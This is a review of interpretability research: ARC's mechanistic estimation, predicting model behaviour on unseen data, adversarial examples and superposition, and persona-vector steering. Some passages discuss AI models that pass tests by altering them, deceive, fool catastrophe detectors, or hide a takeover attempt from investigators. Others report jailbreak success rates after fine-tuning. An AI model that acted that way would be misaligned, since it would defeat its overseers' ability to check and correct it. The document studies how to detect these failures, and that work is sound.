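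It takes about 1.5 million trials without a failure to show by sampling, with 95% confidence, that an event is rarer than 2 in a million. Those trials would give a valid statistical bound, whereas the 30% figure is an average error. Wu and colleagues could measure that error only because they had the true probabilities from far more sampling.

All of these were untrained networks. Their weights were random, and they had not learned to do anything.

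ARC is also trying to improve the method for deeper networks. In June 2026, it opened a contest with the company AIcrowd for estimators that work on random networks with width 256 and 8 hidden layers, and it plans to award at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". AIcrowd's *Problem setup* explains that correlations between neurons build up from layer to layer, so an estimator that ignores them loses accuracy with depth. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's belief that the best estimators will be mechanistic.

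### What trained models would require

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the results for random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each training step. Cumulant propagation cannot do this yet because it keeps only low-order cumulants, and training can make particular high-order ones important. The algorithm would need some form of advice about which high-order cumulants to track.

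In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less accurate as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

ARC plans to collect the advice during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. The finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Nobody could recover the structure of a network scrambled in this way. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

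By the end of 2025, ARC had made some progress on simpler cases. It had partly worked out how to handle networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second weight matrix. It had also built estimators that compete with sampling on several purely mathematical problems, such as estimating the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 had failed. *AlgZoo* suggests that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully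 understand a large language model.

Real data is a further obstacle, because nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the world to do so. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from its weights. ARC has spent little time on more realistic cases.

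The line between facts about the data and facts about the model is not always clear. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which no analysis of its weights could explain, so an estimator has to take that pattern as given. But if it also took "the model behaves well when asked" as a given fact about the data, it would miss exactly the failures it was meant to find. ARC therefore accepts only simple facts about the data and requires an explanation for everything the model computes from them.

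An estimator also needs a precise definition of the harm whose probability it estimates. *Competing with sampling* suggests a "catastrophe detector" made from AI systems that carefully investigate each output, but notes that a more capable model might learn to fool the detector. Similarly, training a model to lower its estimated risk could find weights for which the estimate is low but the true risk is not, because no theorem limits the estimator's error. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, but has not yet built one.

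Mechanistic anomaly detection is a separate idea for checking individual outputs. It would use an explanation of why a model normally does well to flag outputs that look good for a different reason. For example, if a model usually passes software tests by writing correct code, the method is meant to flag a case where it passes by altering the tests, even though the score is the same. In principle, this could catch both cheating and deliberate deception. According to ARC, however, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while researchers work on explaining why models perform well at all.

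### Christiano's case and the objections

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In the announcement, *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's programme is meant as a backup for that case and relies on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume in their own fields. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The second, which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

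Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that cannot be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

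These odds are personal judgements, and the results so far do little to test the second bet, since a random network has no learned behaviour to explain. In the comments on the announcement, Christiano agreed that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter reported having already calculated from its weights that the 432-parameter model was 95.3019% accurate, but had not published the code. The figure exactly matched a sampled estimate. Random sampling would normally leave a small gap, so the two calculations may have used the same samples.

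Another commenter asked what use an explanation would be if nobody could read it. Christiano answered with the example of a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays poorly. The estimator would never report that the program was doing this, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation would include whatever mechanism caused the poor play. Similarly, if a model began an attempt to take over, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should rise sharply. Christiano conceded that this would not work if the model could also hide the evidence from investigators.

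The most developed objection was that alignment is not a property of a model's computation. Whether an assistant has served someone well depends on what the person meant, what else was happening and who was affected, none of which can be determined from the weights. Even a complete explanation of the model might not show which details matter. The objection is strongest for broad goals such as serving a person's intentions. The critic accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a model took an irreversible action without confirmation.

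Another commenter asked how a property would keep its intended meaning when ARC turns explanations into a training goal. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with questions that have an exact meaning and will move on to things that people can observe. He has some ideas for properties that nobody can define or observe directly, but says they are "far from a complete story".

That commenter also asked why a model that learns to game behavioural tests would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano argues that training on behaviour cannot distinguish two models that act alike on every training example, even if one would act differently elsewhere. Training on a mechanistic estimate could distinguish them, because it would penalise the internal process that leads to the bad behaviour. This assumes the estimator works, and ARC would still have to show that a model could not fool it.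 Christiano says ARC would test its methods against a model deliberately trying to get a good score.

Another critic dismissed the plan as a bet that P = NP, meaning that NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. The reply was that the plan might well fail, but for other reasons. ARC does not claim it can explain every network from its finished weights, and it hopes that watching the training will make the search for explanations manageable. Other commenters asked whether the approach could cover models that keep learning after release, or groups of AI agents that interact over long periods. One also warned that compact explanations of how AI systems work could help people build more powerful systems.

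## Experiments that predict behaviour on unseen data

The Alignment Research Center hopes to eventually calculate from a model's weights how it will behave in new situations. Other researchers test their understanding of a model by examining its internal activity on familiar inputs, predicting what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and running those inputs to check.

An analyst could make such a forecast for the loan model by reading the debt penalty from its weights, even if none of the lender's applicants had enough debt to incur it. Nobody can read such a penalty from the weights of a larger network, so researchers look for other signs of what the model has learned.

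### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first j positions of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- Counting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n), so that it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
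- Nesting: the string is true if it also has o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

Every training string either has equal numbers of each bracket and nests them correctly, like "(())", or does neither, like "()))". The unfamiliar strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers of each bracket but break the nesting rule. Each model's score is the percentage of 1,000 such strings that it labels false, so a model that only counts brackets scores 0% and one that checks nesting scores 100%.

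The models had one, two or three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those scored 100%. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move the score by more than 90 percentage points. Models that learned nesting often converged on it long after they could label the familiar strings accurately.

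Another 18 models followed neither rule. They classified an unfamiliar string as true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one, and so scored about 55%. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. All 18 were among the 30 models with one layer and no weight decay.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier passed through a phase with about the same score. Weight decay, which other researchers believe removes parts a network no longer needs, also seems to remove the shortcut. Accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal the shortcut.

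### Hierarchical heads

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, and it sets how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. Li and colleagues examined the heads at the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They call position j a violation if o(j) < c(j). In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation.

A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold of attention separates the violations from the other positions, whichever of the two gets more. A hierarchical head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Almost all the hierarchical heads were of two types:

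- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other positions if it is not.

In "()))", the last two brackets are violations, and violation-detecting and sign-matching heads both favour them. In ")(((", only the first bracket is a violation. A violation-detecting head favours it, while a sign-matching head favours the other three.

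The positions of violations have no obvious use in a model that only counts, so one would naturally predict that a model with a hierarchical head on familiar strings will apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% labelled more than half of the unfamiliar strings according to the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32% of the models that passed this test had none. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

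Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns, so the heads might provide no information beyond these settings. Li and colleagues compared the predictors by their AUC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | AUC, random split | AUC, unseen training settings |
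|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The random split used 150 models to fit the predictors and the other 120 to test them. For the last column, the researchers held out all 30 models with a given combination of depth and weight decay, and repeated this for other combinations.

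On the random split, the training settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. This test was fairly easy because a third of the models had one layer and never nested. In the harder test, the held-out models differed in only one of the three settings, the number of heads per layer, which has little effect on the rule, so predictions from the settings were bound to be poor. The 0.73 is the more useful result because it shows that the heads can be used to distinguish models that the settings cannot separate.

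The second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Each had about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving to the front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

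The predictor here was a "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" head, defined as a head in the first three layers that gives the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention, just before the model writes the question, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply about 40% for the other 20 models. The AUC on held-out models was 0.76.

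The sign may be weaker here because the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends only to the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

### When removing a head strengthens the rule

Researchers often disable a head to find out what it does, a method called ablation. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which erases any tracking of violations. If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, models should follow the rule less closely after ablation. Models with violation-detecting heads did, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. Sign-matching heads are therefore associated with nesting even though they interfere with it. Disabling one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, had similar effects.

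An indicator can predict an outcome that it works against. For example, blood-pressure tablets in a bathroom cabinet suggest that someone in the house has high blood pressure, even though the tablets lower it. Sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal applies to heads classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, but the forecasts used heads classified on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. Ablating heads classified on familiar strings tended to weaken nesting for both types, so the heads used in the forecasts may support the rule more than the reversal suggests. In the question models, disabling the heads changed the average score by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the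 reversal can happen, not that it is a general result.

Another ablation result matters more for guarantees: flattening the attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The difference may arise because the models have backup components that make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere.

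### Predicting whether one answer is right

Causal evidence did much better in a study of a larger model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers were correct, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks:

- IOI (indirect object identification): find the name that is not repeated in a short passage.
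- PriceTag: decide whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL: name the country that a city is in.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction to show no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, the researchers started with a simple account of how the model reaches a correct answer. In RAVEL, the model works out the country from the city and then states the country. They then swapped activations between prompts to find the part that represents the middle step. If they move the part that represents the country from a prompt about Paris to one about Tokyo, the answer should change from Japan to France.

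Counterfactual simulation uses the same kind of swap to judge a new answer:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the activations that represent the middle step.
2. Insert those activations into several familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the output changes as the account predicts. In RAVEL, the output should become the country that the model named for the new prompt.

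A high count suggests that the model used its normal mechanism, so its answer is probably right. The method doesn't require the correct answer.

Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. It trains a probe to predict the value of the middle step, such as the country, from the same activations. The probability the probe gives to the most likely value is used as the confidence that the answer is right. This confidence should be low if the activations lie between those for two countries or far from those for any country.

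Huang and colleagues created unfamiliar prompts by changing details that should not affect how to solve the task, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They compared their methods with the model's own confidence (the probability it gives to its output) and with ordinary probes trained to distinguish right from wrong answers. AUC here is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The table shows five of the ten tests and, for each, the best of four confidence scores.

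| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe at last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, added misleading option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage came mostly from performing well when the prompts changed. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. Changing the currency cut the probe's score by about a third but had little effect on counterfactual simulation. An ordinary probe can use any feature that correlates with correct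 answers in its training data, and many of those features are not informative on other data.

Scores also depend on the details of the method. The PriceTag figure of 0.856 comes from a version that extracts the final yes or no from the output. A simpler version that compares the first tokens of the output scored only 0.624. Value probing scored 0.777 on PriceTag and 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names.

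A feature can also have a strong causal effect but be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues found such features in earlier layers, and suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). MMLU's subjects share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the causal account covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer.

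### Whether the two studies conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features that the model uses "can reliably signal model behavior". Their results are compatible with those of the bracket experiment, because the two sets of results concern different questions. But their conclusion conflicts with the bracket experiment if it is taken as a claim about all behaviour, because in that experiment heads that helped nesting and heads that hindered it predicted nesting about equally well.

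Li and colleagues compare many models and ask which rule each has learned. They need activations only from familiar inputs, so they can make the forecast before seeing any unfamiliar input. Whether a model has a hierarchical head is a fact about the whole model, so it can't distinguish that model's right answers from its wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation can, but it requires running the model on the unfamiliar prompt first. It also requires a known account of how to solve the task, while the bracket forecast is about which of two possible rules the model follows.

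Correlational evidence is therefore enough for choosing between finished models, but a developer who wants to change a model needs to know what causes its behaviour. For example, adding sign-matching heads to make a model nest could make it worse.

### Forecasts for image classifiers

Correlational forecasts have also worked on models that people use in practice. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare their approach to the use of cholesterol levels, which helped doctors anticipate heart disease before anyone had worked out the mechanism. They studied the layer just before a classifier's output, where the activations for each class of images form a cloud of points. One of their measures, effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that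 matter for telling classes apart.

Networks with a low effective dimension, or a low score on a related measure called utility, tended to do worse on new classes even when their accuracy on familiar classes was nearly the same. A further test compared older and newer weights for 20 network designs from a public library. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older ones scored higher on both measures, they also did better on new classes. Because these tests involve training a new final layer for the new classes, they show how reusable a network's features are, not whether the original model would keep behaving in the same way.

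Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use circuits instead. They extract a circuit for each class in two domains, such as photographs and sketches, and measure the similarity S_ij between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. A model's score is

average of S_ii − average of S_ij for i ≠ j

The score is high if each class keeps its own circuit when the domain changes. Across 48 image classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy in a domain left out of training. The correlation was 0.58 for CKA, a standard method that compares activations.

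Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the chance of putting two models' average scores in the wrong order falls at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of randomly sampled domains. To extend this result to accuracy, they assume that a more accurate model always has a higher average score. With enough domains, this would produce a correlation of exactly 1. The observed correlation is lower, which could be due to the benchmark having only four domains or to exceptions to the assumption.

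### From many models to one

A forecast based on a group of models does not bound how often any one of them will fail. About 1 in 25 of the deeper bracket models with a hierarchical head did not mostly follow the nesting rule, and the head does not indicate which ones. Even a correct forecast is a weak guarantee, because a model needed to label only just over half of the unfamiliar strings correctly to count as nesting. Sampling gives a firmer guarantee where unfamiliar strings are available, so forecasts are more useful before such inputs exist.

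The bracket and question tasks were also designed around two known rules, but the shortcut turned out to be a third. Nobody has a similar list of the rules a chatbot might have learned for giving medical advice. Training hundreds of copies to find a reliable sign takes little compute for tiny models but a lot for large ones. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to matter less as models grow. The tasks Huang and colleagues chose are closer to ordinary use, but they too require knowing at least part of the mechanism in advance.

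### Prediction as a standard

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that explanations of a model could count as evaluation if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In a hypothetical example, a neuron causes a system to translate "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, that data can't show whether the neuron detects the profession or the gender. The two interpretations make different predictions about a woman who is a doctor, and only one of them implies that the model is biased.

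Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention and probes) and find that none clearly meets all three standards. They judge that attention fails all three, including prediction. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since the forecasts for the bracket models came from attention patterns.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which opened in 2026, scores predictions about model behaviour. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Most other interpretability contests don't score such predictions. For example, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one that scored how well methods locate circuits and causal variables inside a model.

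*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants submit programs that predict whether a model will still solve a maths problem after the problem is changed. Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renaming variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typos. To create the altered versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program with adjustable inputs, such as the side lengths of a triangle. In early trials, rephrasing one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%.

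The plan was for 150 training problems, 30 secret test problems and at least eight models, or about 240 test cases. One track allows models of any size. The other, for methods that need a lot of computation, allows only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The score is the percentage of correct predictions, and guessing would give 50%. In preliminary tests on one model, a probe of the activations averaged 58.37%, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning averaged 69.23%. Scores varied between test batches by about 7.5 points for the probe and 10 for the classifier, so the probe's lead over guessing is small given this variation.

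The definition of "robust" is loose, because a model counts as non-robust only if it fails on most of the altered versions. A model that fails on 40% of them can still count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out unclear cases. Entrants are allowed to use a model's outputs and probabilities as well as its activations, so a high score would not prove that examining the activations had helped.

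Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the contest's website, describes a simpler version with two models, one robust and one that relies on a spurious pattern. A program could do well in that version just by recognising which model it had been given. Using eight or more models, with a separate label for each problem, makes it harder to succeed this way.

Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December. No results appear to have been published as of 5 December.

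## Experiments that trace unstable behaviour to internal features

To make a model's behaviour more stable, a developer has to find what makes it shift, change that cause and check that the shift stops. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers that change their answer when an image is altered very slightly, and on language models whose character changes during a conversation or after fine-tuning (further training on new data).

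### Fragile patterns in images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn patterns that do predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. Earlier researchers had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by flukes in the training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

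Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is brighter than usual by 0.01 in photographs of dogs and darker by 0.01 in photographs of cats, with independent random variation of about 0.1. A single pixel barely helps to tell the animals apart, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.001, so it identifies the animal almost perfectly. However, brightening every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.02, which a person would hardly notice, gives it the average brightness of a dog photograph.

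Ilyas and colleagues define this for a label y of +1 or −1 and a pattern f that gives each input a number, scaled to average zero. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Useful patterns that fail this condition are "non-robust". To find out whether they are enough to learn from, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else pointed to the right answer:

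1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

When the new classes were chosen at random, the classifier labelled 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then get the test images wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

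Removing fragile patterns from training images made classifiers more robust. Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked inputs. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

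This account also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns from the data. Of five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some attacks have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Other papers question what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small pieces of ordinary features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

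### Features that share directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues linked adversarial examples to how networks store information. A layer can represent more internal features than it has numbers, provided that few are active at once, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is superposition. If feature i is active with strength a_i along a direction v_i of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

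a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference, and on ordinary inputs it stays small.

An attacker can make the interference between features large. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 unrelated features, and the attacker can raise any feature by 0.2. Raising "dog" alone adds 0.2 to the reading along its direction. Raising the other 50 as well adds another 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

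Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack by varying the amount of it. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. It packs in more features when each one is rarer in the training data. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from 100% of inputs down to 10%, and attacked each network with changes of about 10% of an input's usual size. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions.

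Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more stable than their level of superposition would suggest, so the way features overlap seems to matter as well as their number.

Researchers cannot yet set the amount of superposition in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis varied the robustness of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and looked for signs of superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust copies more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that fewer features were sharing directions. Ilyas and colleagues' account could also explain this result, because a network that has dropped its fragile patterns has fewer features to reconstruct. A strong attack also raised the number of active autoencoder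 features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a weaker one raised it only to 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In their synthetic task, each class has its own input features, and the right label is the class whose features add up to the most, so anyone can check whether an altered input still belongs to its original class. A table of weights W compresses the input into a few numbers, and each class c has a list of weights w_c that reads its score from them. For a fixed total change to the input, the best way to turn class j into class k is to move in the direction

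δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This also changes the features of unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with w_k − w_j. A standard gradient-based attack found almost the same directions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had enough dimensions to give each class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

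The arrangement of features also determined whether attacks transferred to other networks. With independent features, each random seed led to a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between the output weights to predict how a successful attack would change the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The higher correlation is partly a result of the design, because an attack that must act through only two dimensions cannot avoid changing the other scores. Attacks also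 succeeded on the networks with ten dimensions, where interference explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Strong weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. The number of main directions of variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay seemed to remove a fragile shortcut from the bracket models, so a setting that makes one kind of behaviour more stable may make another kind less stable.

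In both accounts, networks share weaknesses because they share training data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself, so any network that relies on a fragile pattern is fragile too. Stevinson and colleagues think the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other patterns it overlaps with there.

Each side has a result that the other does not easily explain. In the synthetic task, the label depends on plain sums, with no fragile pattern to exploit, yet attacks work once directions overlap. It is not obvious how interference could explain why a classifier trained on pictures of other things labelled "dog" learns to recognise dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate combinations of useful circuits, and that a new network can learn from these combinations, but none of their experiments tests this.

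It is also unclear how much of the problem superposition causes in large models. Some researchers now argue that most single neurons are readable. Even if they are, some overlap is unavoidable in the language model Llama 3 8B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token to choose among more than 128,000 possible next tokens.

### Directions for character traits

Language models can become unstable without an attacker. Fine-tuning for one purpose may make a model more flattering or more willing to invent facts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to such a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works roughly as follows:

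1. Turn the description into contrasting instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be candid.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, and record its activations.
3. Average the activations for answers that show the trait, and separately for answers that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

Adding a multiple of the vector while the model generates text strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues also found that movement along the vector reveals character changes caused by fine-tuning.

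It is harder to predict how far such a change will spread, because that depends on how the model is trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a persona appears in the training subject with how often it appears in other subjects. For an unsafe persona, the relationship was less steep when fine-tuning altered deeper layers. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic answers after task-focused fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised training increased them the most, while a method that penalised departures from the original model's outputs produced almost no change.

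Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Training changes the weights to fit the data, so if the added vector already supplies the trait, the weights change less to produce it. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) examined its side effects when the training data is harmless. They recommend the method because it preserves scores on the knowledge test MMLU.

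Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether this steering also preserves a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, fine-tuning raised scores for the trained trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results for the strongest steering. Its last two columns give the share of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that succeeded.

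| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Attacks, no steering | Attacks, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91% | 6% |

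Preventative steering usually left most of the trait in place. Steering for hallucination affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. This side effect did not show up in MMLU scores, which moved by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength varied. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently reduced refusals, and steering may mostly have reversed that. Steering for sycophancy had smaller effects, which depended on the test. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench figure stayed the same, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

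The method may not work in reverse either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) subtracted a harmful persona's direction while fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which should have pushed the weights to learn the persona. The resulting model gave 12 misaligned answers out of 2,400, the same as without steering.

### The Assistant Axis

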